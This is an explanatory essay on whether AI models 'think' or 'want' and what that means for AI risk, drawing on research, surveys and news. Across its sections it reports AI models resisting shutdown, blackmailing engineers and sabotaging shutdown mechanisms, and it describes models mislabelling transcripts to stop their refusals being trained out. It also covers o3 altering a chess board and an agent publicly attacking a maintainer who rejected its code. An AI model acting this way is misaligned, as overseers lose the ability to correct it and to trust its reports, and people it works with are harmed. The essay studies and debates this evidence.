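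A survival drive would explain the interference, but so would a strong tendency to finish tasks, or confusion about which of two instructions took priority. The models' behaviour depended on how clearly the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, and on where that instruction appeared. Models obeyed it less when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, than when it was in the user's message. A survival drive gives no reason to expect that difference. Confusion can't fully explain the behaviour either, because when Palisade wrote that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", resistance fell in most models but rose from 93% to 97% in Grok 4.

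Human-like wording is common well beyond these stories. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined a year of long-paper abstracts from ACL, a leading language technology conference, along with news articles from the same period. They found some human-like description of AI in 74% of the abstracts and 88% of the articles, and the descriptions were becoming more human-like at every research venue they tracked.

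Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for mental verbs such as "learns" and "knows" used with "AI" or "ChatGPT". Writers seldom paired them, according to Digital Journal, and News From The States reports that this surprised the researchers. Their result is compatible with the 88% figure, though the two seem to conflict, because an article with one human-like phrase counts in full towards the 88% but adds almost nothing to a count of word pairs. A search for "knows" may also miss a headline about blackmail.

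Such wording may also matter less to readers than its critics think. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave American adults articles that referred either to how models "think and make the decisions they do" or to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no immediate difference to readers' views, including those on losing control of AI. Articles about the dangers of AI did shift opinion. So readers of the blackmail stories probably react more to the blackmail than to the word "believed", though the experiment doesn't show what effect years of such wording might have.

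### The parallel with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compares research on scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs of American Sign Language and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. By 1978 many linguists and primatologists thought they were close to a breakthrough.

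Then the psychologist Herb Terrace, at first an enthusiast himself, documented every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers. The trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. One famous "sentence" of 16 signs consisted of repeated demands for an orange. Terrace proposed that the chimpanzees had learned to keep signing until the treat arrived, rather than to use language.

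Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming repeats several of these mistakes. One is relying on anecdotes, as the ape researchers did with "water bird". In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

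Many studies also lack a hypothesis and a proper control condition. In one study, models played chess against a powerful program, and OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that result, but the study's definition of a "hack" also covered unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. In another study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so, as we would expect from models that follow instructions.

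Their third criticism is that the field has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and wavers between them. Nobody would be alarmed by this, but when the choice is between finishing a task and shutting down, the same wavering is called "resisting shutdown" and the story makes it seem threatening. Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the scenario in the blackmail test closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

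One case of blackmail is weak evidence that a model has a lasting drive to avoid replacement if the model would probably resort to blackmail without that drive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader sees a 10% chance that the model has the drive and a 90% chance that it is only continuing a story in which blackmail is the obvious next scene. If the model would resort to blackmail in 96% of runs in the first case and 90% in the second, seeing it happen once multiplies the odds of the drive by 0.96/0.90, which raises the reader's estimate from 10% to 10.6%. A less dramatic test that gives the model several options could be much more informative. If the drive would lead to obstruction in 60% of runs and continuing the story would lead to it in only 10%, one case of obstruction would raise the estimate from 10% to 40%.

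The fourth criticism is of exaggerated interpretation, especially the use of mental language. "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" showed that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. That doesn't show that a model knows when it is being tested itself, just as a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't thereby know whether its own computer is indoors. Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor playing a gangster, since the performance is little evidence of how the actor behaves off stage.

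They do not call scheming impossible, "or even unlikely in future AI models". They give reasons to expect it, such as training that rewards the wrong thing and the many examples of people scheming in the training text. They say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously, and they concede that the chimpanzee comparison does not hold for the speed at which AI is improving.

The comparison with Nim also fails because the only question about his signs was whether they were language, whereas a threatening email does harm whether the system that wrote it had a lasting motive or was following a borrowed storyline. In reply to a similar objection, Summerfield and colleagues argue that a capable but compliant model is less of a risk because people can tell it what to do. That is true of models that comply, but Grok 4 kept interfering after Palisade had told it not to.

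### When a mental word makes a prediction

Mental words can still be useful as short hypotheses about what a system will do next. "It wants to avoid replacement" implies that the model will obstruct its replacement by different means in different settings, and less often when obstruction would achieve nothing. Dennett calls this kind of prediction the intentional stance. "It produced an email containing a threat" is less likely to be wrong, but it implies nothing about the next case. Someone who allows only such descriptions may record a threat, an altered file and a false report as three unrelated faults and miss a common cause.

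Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, give an example of what we would lose by banning mental terms. Suppose a new model interferes with shutdowns less often than an old one. It may have a weaker tendency to preserve itself, or it may have become more reluctant to meddle with any process people have set up. Both explanations fit the result, but they predict different behaviour when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown.

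The defence works only if someone goes on to check the prediction. Järviniemi and colleagues, also at the AI Security Institute, set out to do so, partly in response to *Lessons from a Chimp*. They registered their questions before collecting more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings. In one, an assistant that ranks messages for a chief executive comes across a recommendation to discontinue it. The researchers varied 12 features of the settings independently. Six should matter to a strategist, such as a stated goal, a conflict with people's aims, a threat of replacement, and whether misbehaviour would achieve anything. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. They then fitted a model of the form

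odds of misbehaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

where b is a baseline and each c is the effect of one feature. On this scale a feature that doubles the odds takes a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%.

The two groups of features explained behaviour about equally well. Giving a model a goal, or putting its aims in conflict with people's, increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where there was a clear effect. Threats had less consistent effects. Whether the misbehaviour would work made little difference, although this would be expected to matter to a system that was scheming to achieve something. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive the misbehaviour, but note that the models may have missed the cues, which were often subtle. More capable models reacted more to conflicts of aims, although in one setting the recent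 Claude models were often just asking the user for clarification.

Järviniemi and colleagues also guarded against what they call circular analysis. At first they typically saw no misbehaviour and had to adjust the settings to get any. If researchers adjust a threatening scenario until a model misbehaves and then remove the threat, misbehaviour will tend to fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because they tuned only the first version. To avoid this, the team tuned its settings on random combinations of features.

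The trap affects how we should read *SchemeArena*, in which Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios and tested five models as agents. They found that an explicit long-term goal did more than anything else to produce scheming, which agrees with the institute's result. But they had selected scenarios in which at least one model schemed when it had such a goal and a hint to pursue it. Some of the drop in scheming when they removed the goal may therefore come from the selection.

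Fortune (2026) reports that Google DeepMind found that sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, and that businesses' real prompts almost never did. But the article also describes an experiment at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash sometimes disabled the mechanism for shutting down another model, although Song, one of the researchers, said the prompts did not stress goals.

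### Evidence for a motive, and against one

The clearest evidence for something like a motive comes from a grading task. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether Sonnet had complied. The right answer was always no. The researchers varied one sentence about how developers would use the answer in training.

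When that sentence said that a "non-compliant" label would train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. The rate was 16.7% when the sentence said instead that a "compliant" label would train out compliance, and 27.8% when there was no such sentence. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the consequence was reversed. The transcripts were the same each time, so the stated consequence must have influenced the labels. Saying that a model protects behaviour it favours lets us predict which way its errors will go, whereas saying only that it makes labelling errors does not.

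The picture of a schemer is also misleading here, because the behaviour that the Claude models protected was refusal to take part in surveillance or in experiments meant to distress AI systems, which many people would applaud. The wrong labels are still a problem for anyone who relies on them. The tendency also wasn't fixed, since Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7% under a stricter definition of compliance, largely because it often declined to give a label. Four models from other companies had error rates between 1.1% and 14.4% under the original wording, but the comparison between companies is weak because Lynch and colleagues had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

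Anthropic now favours an explanation of the blackmail that involves no lasting drive. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model used no tools. They argue that when the model was placed in an office scenario with an email account, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what its pre-training text suggested an AI would do. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though a deep urge to survive should not depend much on a name. Further training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories about AIs that behave well, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

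Sceptics can fairly cite this as support for the comparison with an actor. But an agent that treats its prompt as a thriller may have a working email account, so it could do real harm while playing its part.

The same research gives a reason to distrust good results. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A model's refusal to blackmail is therefore no better a guide to how it behaves in general than the blackmail was. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario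 and a corporate espionage scenario on four newer models, which refused or hedged. The paper suggests that developers' training now covers these well-known scenarios.

Measuring a model's internal states could distinguish between the explanations better than running more scenarios of the same kind. Järviniemi and colleagues describe their method as "behaviourist", and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. A stronger test would resemble the experiment that swapped Texas for California. Researchers would look for an internal state that represents the coming replacement, suppress it, and see whether the blackmail stops while the model's other work continues normally. If suppressing the same state also stopped obstruction in a setting with no affair and no engineer, "it wants to avoid replacement" would describe something in the model that holds across situations.

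*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts much of the criticism of laboratory tests and proposes monitoring real incidents instead. Lynch and colleagues mention one in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a charting library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. No researcher had closed off the agent's other options. But this is a single anecdote, like the TaskRabbit story. To predict whether the agent would do it again, we would need to know what its owner had told it to do and how it reacts when other people reject its contributions.

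## Do beliefs about machine minds explain who worries about AI?

A bad argument about whether machines think can still change how much people worry about AI. Someone who hears that a chatbot "wants" to survive may become frightened without asking whether a language model can want anything, and someone who hears that it only predicts words may stop worrying. Finding out how often this happens requires studying how people react to such claims.

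If people who think AI has goals also tend to worry about it, the correlation could have several explanations. The belief may cause the worry. People who were already worried may have read about scheming and started describing machines that way. Or a job in AI safety may have given them both the worry and the vocabulary. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers have to change either the belief or the worry and see whether the other changes too.

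### What AI experts believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

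People who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The survey statement closest to a question about consciousness was that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that we should care about. Agreement with it had little to do with the other answers.

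The averages for each profession complicate this picture:

| Statement | Agree (all) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
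| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

Safety researchers and academics were only half a point apart on whether AIs will have goals, but 1.7 points apart on whether the risks are overstated, and almost as far apart on the off switch. So the two groups seem to disagree more about whether people can keep control of AI than about whether it will have goals. This evidence is weak, because every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that it comes from just seven people. Their higher score on AI welfare is weak evidence for the same reason.

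Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety research worried less. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems as they become more capable) well or fairly well, 15% thought that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship on the subject. The correlation is also modest. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival) had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

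The survey also included a small experiment in which Field randomly assigned each person one of four texts. Three warned about advanced technology: a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article that didn't mention catastrophe. Worry rose slightly afterwards, but the increase could have been due to chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even a clear effect wouldn't have shown whether beliefs about machine minds explain worry, because the texts differed in many other ways.

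### The reasons people give

Agreeing with a statement doesn't reveal why a person holds a view. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for reasons in interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests often talk for two or three hours. They used almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summaries down into conclusions and their supporting premises, including unstated ones. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions at each step and produced a final one. This process yielded 1,943 conclusions.

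Only 35 of them, under 2%, concerned the consciousness, sentience or moral status of AI. By comparison, 324 concerned aligning and controlling AI, and 209 concerned human extinction. (The count leaves out talk about consciousness that had nothing to do with AI's risks or effects, so guests may have discussed the subject much more than this.)

Goals and drives came up more often. In eight chains of reasoning, guests argued that AI is a tool with no will of its own, so the real danger is human misuse. In six, they argued that AI lacks the drive to dominate because people design it, whereas animals evolved. The only more common argument against extinction, made in ten chains, was that nobody can see a credible route to superintelligence any time soon. The most common pessimistic argument, made in 14 chains by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligent system would pursue goals that leave no place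 for people. Five other pessimistic chains shared the premise that such a system need not be conscious or resemble a human mind.

Even a guest who brings up an AI's drives may disagree with an opponent about something else. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said that evolution built the desire to dominate into social species, and that people have no significant incentive to build it into AI. Koçak and colleagues compared his argument with that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%. They traced the disagreement to three questions: whether superintelligence will arrive gradually, whether good AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether people could invent countermeasures, as they usually do, for a disaster that allows no second chance. The comparison doesn't include LeCun's point about dominance because nothing in Yampolskiy's argument contradicts it. Yampolskiy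 argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of software that keeps rewriting itself, whatever its goals.

Across all the opposing pairs on extinction, about 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts and only 4% about definitions. If the two sides disagreed mainly about what "thinks" or "wants" means, definitions should make up a larger share. The 4% may be too low, because guests left about 40% of their definitional premises unsaid and the models had to infer them. Definitions made up about 10% of the basic disagreements in the debate about AI companions, where some guests argued that a simulated partner lacks the inner life a real relationship needs, but that debate was too small for the difference to be reliable.

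Koçak and colleagues asked two doctoral students to check 200 chains, and both accepted 196 of them without reservation. But the students compared the chains with the models' summaries, so they couldn't catch anything the summaries had left out or distorted. And the study covers what people said in support of their views, which may not be what led them to those views.

Some sceptics base their case on claims about minds. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects sceptical arguments in order to rebut them. One is that nobody fully understands consciousness or morality, so nobody can predict what AI will be like, and safety research is a waste of time. The paper also quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that people who worry about AI overlook "the enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence". Many of the other arguments are about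 timing (superintelligence is centuries away) or priorities (other problems matter more), and a sceptic could make those while believing that today's chatbots have minds.

### Hinton and Ng

Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng agreed in 2023 that language models understand the world, but they still disagree about the danger. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Ng used to lead Google Brain, an AI research group. They talked in June, soon after Hinton left Google and began to warn about AI. Analytics India Magazine reports that both men wanted AI researchers to reach a consensus about risk, as climate scientists had. Ng wrote afterwards that they both thought models understand the world, and that a shared view on questions like this would help researchers agree about the risks.

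Ng was more guarded in a newsletter, *Does AI understand the world*. Ng wrote that understanding is a question for philosophy because there is no agreed scientific test for it, but that models do understand the world "to some extent". Evidence from Othello-GPT persuaded Ng. Researchers had trained this model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, yet it seemed to have built an internal picture of the board.

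Ng and Hinton did not go on to agree about risk. In October, SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted Ng's claim that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Hinton replied publicly that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which does not fit well with the idea that companies spread this fear to protect their business. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* describes a lecture he gave in Toronto that month on whether models understand what they are doing and whether AI threatens human existence. Ng wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*.

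Ng's position has changed little since then. By August 2026, according to R&D World, he acknowledged that AI creates cybersecurity risks but accused prominent laboratories of fearmongering. He said their aim was to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models", which anyone can download.

Hinton now makes a much stronger claim about minds. *Hinton吹哨了：AI已经有意识* ("Hinton blows the whistle: AI is already conscious"; 听雨, 2026) quotes an interview in which he said he believes AI systems are already conscious. He mentioned a chatbot that had asked researchers whether they were testing it. The researchers wrote that the chatbot was "aware" of the test, and Hinton pointed out that in everyday speech "aware" means much the same as "conscious". This argument is weak, because a program can detect a test without experiencing anything. Hinton added that he seldom talks about consciousness because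 it puts people off his other messages about safety. If he is right about his audience, claims about conscious machines may make people worry less, although this is only his impression.

Hinton's argument about extinction doesn't depend on consciousness. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes his warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". This claim about goals could be true of a system that feels nothing. Sina's *AI教父辛顿：AI已经具备意识 人类若不友好相处就完了* (2026) reports that in October Hinton told the Telegraph again that AI is conscious, and said that people must get along with it or be finished. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that in November he said people are creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind.

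Ng's case shows that a person can think models understand the world and still not be very worried. It doesn't show how common that is, and by understanding "to some extent" Ng may mean much less than Hinton means by understanding. The two men disagree most visibly about whether people will keep control of AI and whether the companies that warn about it are sincere.

### Do warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms?

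Critics of these warnings often say they draw attention away from harms AI is already doing. A writer in The Wire Science makes a version of this charge that also relies on a claim about minds. The writer sees no obvious path from models that work "by predicting the next word, sound, or pixel" to an AI with hostile intent, and asks why the people who build and profit from AI are the ones warning of its existential risk. One answer the writer gives is that talking about a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with the harms they already cause.

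Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Every group was more concerned about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about extinction. In a University of Zurich statement, Gilardi said that public discussion of the two kinds of risk "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

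Because Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, their comparison can show cause and effect, which neither Field's correlations nor the podcast study can. But the result answers only part of the charge, because participants could report being very concerned about both extinction and job losses. A parliament with time for only one AI bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose between them. Reading a few headlines is also very different from following the news for years.

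*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further than the evidence in the other direction. It cites Hoes and Gilardi's finding that reading about extinction didn't make people less worried about present harms as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It also argues that worries about AI usually support one another. If they did, reading about extinction should have made people more worried about present harms, which the study did not find.

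The experiments also varied how catastrophic the news was, not whether it described machines as thinking. Hou and colleagues, who did vary such wording, found that it made little or no immediate difference to readers' views. Neither study changed anyone's settled belief about whether AI has goals, so a deeper belief of that kind could still affect how much people worry. (Experiments on blame ask a separate question, who people hold responsible when something goes wrong.)

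Warnings about extinction may have a different drawback. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to take more part in governing AI, argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They give psychological reasons, such as people's reluctance to think about death, and report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages but not beliefs about minds. If they are right, a campaign that warns about extinction will win less support than one that spends the same amount warning about jobs, even if the extinction warnings don't make anyone less worried about work.

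## Which risk arguments hold without a machine mind, and which need one?

Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng agree that language models understand the world but disagree about how dangerous AI is, so at least part of their disagreement must have another source. To find out what an argument about AI depends on, one can restate it without disputed words such as "understand" and see how much of it still holds.

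The Australian philosopher David Chalmers calls this the *method of elimination* in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, so they disagree only about what the phrase means.

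To use the method, the two sides ban the word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. Settling that disagreement should settle at least part of the original dispute. For example, people who disagree over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer will still disagree over whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. If the two sides can't find such a sentence, they were probably arguing about the word, as people who disagree over whether Pluto is a planet may be.

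Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, gave similar advice in 2008 in *Taboo Your Words*. In his example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. With "sound" banned, Albert says that the air vibrates and Barry says that nobody hears anything, and they no longer disagree. Banning a word can also expose a disagreement the word was hiding. A group of futurists may all expect "artificial intelligence" within thirty years, but turn out to expect different things when they have to describe it without that phrase or the word "think". Yudkowsky warns against inventing a new word to replace the banned one, and says people should describe what they would observe and what goes on inside the machine.

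The method can mislead when a language has no other words for the thing in question, which matters for the word "conscious". Chalmers imagines a language whose only moral word is "good". Its speakers could not restate their moral disagreements without it, but those disagreements might still be real. Similarly, being unable to explain red without colour words doesn't show that red is an illusion.

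We can test an argument about AI by restating it without the words "thinks", "understands", "wants", "decides" or "only predicts". If the argument no longer works, we can put back the weakest sense of "thinks" that repairs it. The senses, from weakest to strongest, are performing a task, behaving in a goal-directed way, having internal states that work like beliefs and plans, and being conscious. Chalmers uses a similar method, the "subscript gambit", in which he replaces a disputed word with numbered versions and asks which of them the two sides disagree about.

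### Misuse, accidents and a slow loss of influence

The argument about misuse does not require a machine to have a mind. For example, someone who could not write a program to break into a hospital's computers could get one from an AI system and use it. The attacker intends the harm, and the system only has to write the program. A sceptic could also dispute the argument without bringing in minds, by replying that the system adds little to what the attacker could find elsewhere, or that it helps the hospital's defenders at least as much.

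Accidents require even less of the machine. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital, which then handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on trades made in 45 minutes. The trades were placed by a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm's router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades, which Power Peg needed in order to stop, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 the firm added new code that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened, the eighth server started Power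 Peg and kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning Power Peg, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but exceeding the limit did not stop the orders.

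An SEC press release described the trading router as "unable to recognize when orders had been filled". We can avoid the word "recognize" by saying that the router never received the count of completed trades. This wording doesn't change the loss, and it makes the remedy clearer.

The Knight case shows that software can do great harm without wanting anything. It can't tell us how often an AI agent will do harm, since it involved one old fault in one firm. But small risks add up over a long job, as in the earlier example of an agent with a 1% risk per step. In general, if each step has a probability *p* of being harmful, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in *n* steps is

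P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step. Over 5,000 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. To keep that chance below 1%, the risk per step would have to be about 2 in a million.

Independence means that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next no more or less likely. Software mistakes often aren't independent. Seven of Knight's servers processed the orders correctly, while the eighth got them wrong continuously. If one agent in a thousand has a fault that makes everything it does harmful, and the rest are harmless, any given agent has a 0.1% chance of doing harm in 5,000 steps, compared with 99.3% under independence. But the faulty agent takes 5,000 harmful actions, so the average is five per agent in both cases. Independence therefore affects whether the harm comes as many small incidents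 or a few huge ones, and a company that assumes it may prepare for the wrong kind.

If a check catches 99% of harmful actions before the software carries them out, the 99.3% falls to about 5%. The 5% figure assumes the check doesn't miss the same cases the agent gets wrong, which is doubtful if the checker is another copy of the same model. The formula also treats all harm alike, whether the agent deletes a stray file or a hospital's records.

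The third argument that needs only capability is about society as a whole. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. They say economies and governments serve people fairly well today because people vote, strike and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because companies and states depend on people's work. Anyone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because customers have wages to spend.

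If machines do the work better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on influencing politics and public opinion, which makes the change harder to stop. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose their say over where the economy is going. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities.

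The argument does not require a machine that wants power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and says that no single agent causes it. But the argument does require very capable AI. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will eventually outcompete people at nearly everything, including the work they would otherwise move on to. Someone who thinks that people will always be better at some large category of valuable work can reject that assumption, and with it the conclusion.

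In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to this scenario, and to a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, on different grounds that also involve no claim about minds. In both scenarios, developments feed on one another and always make matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect, so the expectation of losing control could start political movements long before anyone has lost it. Expectations affect banks in a similar way. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail.

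Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the question of why people wouldn't organise to stop the process. They answered that pressure in one area spills into others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law. That explains how opposition could fail, but not why it would. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but Jedlička thinks the conflict over AI could itself be among the most consequential disruptions.

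### Would a conscious machine be more dangerous?

VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, argues that people who expect machines to become conscious and then turn on their makers, as they tend to in films, are confusing consciousness with intelligence, which is a matter of what a system can do. VanRullen imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI conscious and changes nothing else. The AI would be no more intelligent than before, and it is hard to see why anyone should be more afraid of it. VanRullen also quotes Stuart Russell, who argues that if you have analysed a program and found that it will destroy the human race, learning that running it also produces consciousness doesn't change your prediction.

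Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take much the same view in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their best guess is that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, need not be conscious. They compare this to a robot arm, which works without the blood a human arm needs. They define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which follows Yudkowsky's own advice to describe what one would observe. They think asking whether ChatGPT "really understands" soon becomes a quibble over definitions, and they would rather ask what it can do.

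VanRullen defines existential risk as a threat from a system with both the capability and the objective to eradicate humanity, but then treats the risk as rising with intelligence alone, which leaves out the objective. A brilliant system that reliably did what a careful owner asked would be less of a threat than its intelligence suggests. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom VanRullen quotes, mentions "capabilities and intentions". Arguments that a system will seek power or deceive people depend on what it works towards, so they hold only if its behaviour is at least goal-directed.

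VanRullen describes several indirect ways consciousness could still affect the risk. It might lower the risk, since a conscious system could feel something of what people feel and be reluctant to hurt them. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano compares machines without this capacity to sociopaths, and at least two companies say they are pursuing artificial consciousness partly for safety. But VanRullen acknowledges that conscious beings built nuclear weapons. Consciousness would help protect people only if it made a system reluctant to hurt them.

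Consciousness might also raise the risk if some advanced abilities, such as general reasoning, are impossible without it. VanRullen calls this possibility "conscious supremacy", a term borrowed from the neuroscientist Ken Mogi. Companies would then have to build conscious systems, knowingly or not, to build very capable ones. But the danger would still come from the abilities, and we can test for those without knowing whether the system is conscious. Even if an unconscious machine could never be clever enough to be dangerous, that would not be reassuring, because nobody can reliably tell which machines are unconscious.

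A conscious AI might also turn on people because they mistreat it. Battelle (2026), in *On Suleyman's Conjecture*, summarises a related argument from supporters of AI rights, who fear that denying those rights would lead to a confrontation that people would surely lose. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, fears nearly the opposite. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, objects to the document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution and uses in training, because it describes Claude's moral status and consciousness as "deeply uncertain". He predicts that a model trained this way will act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections, and writes that it may well be impossible to control something that "believes it may be conscious".

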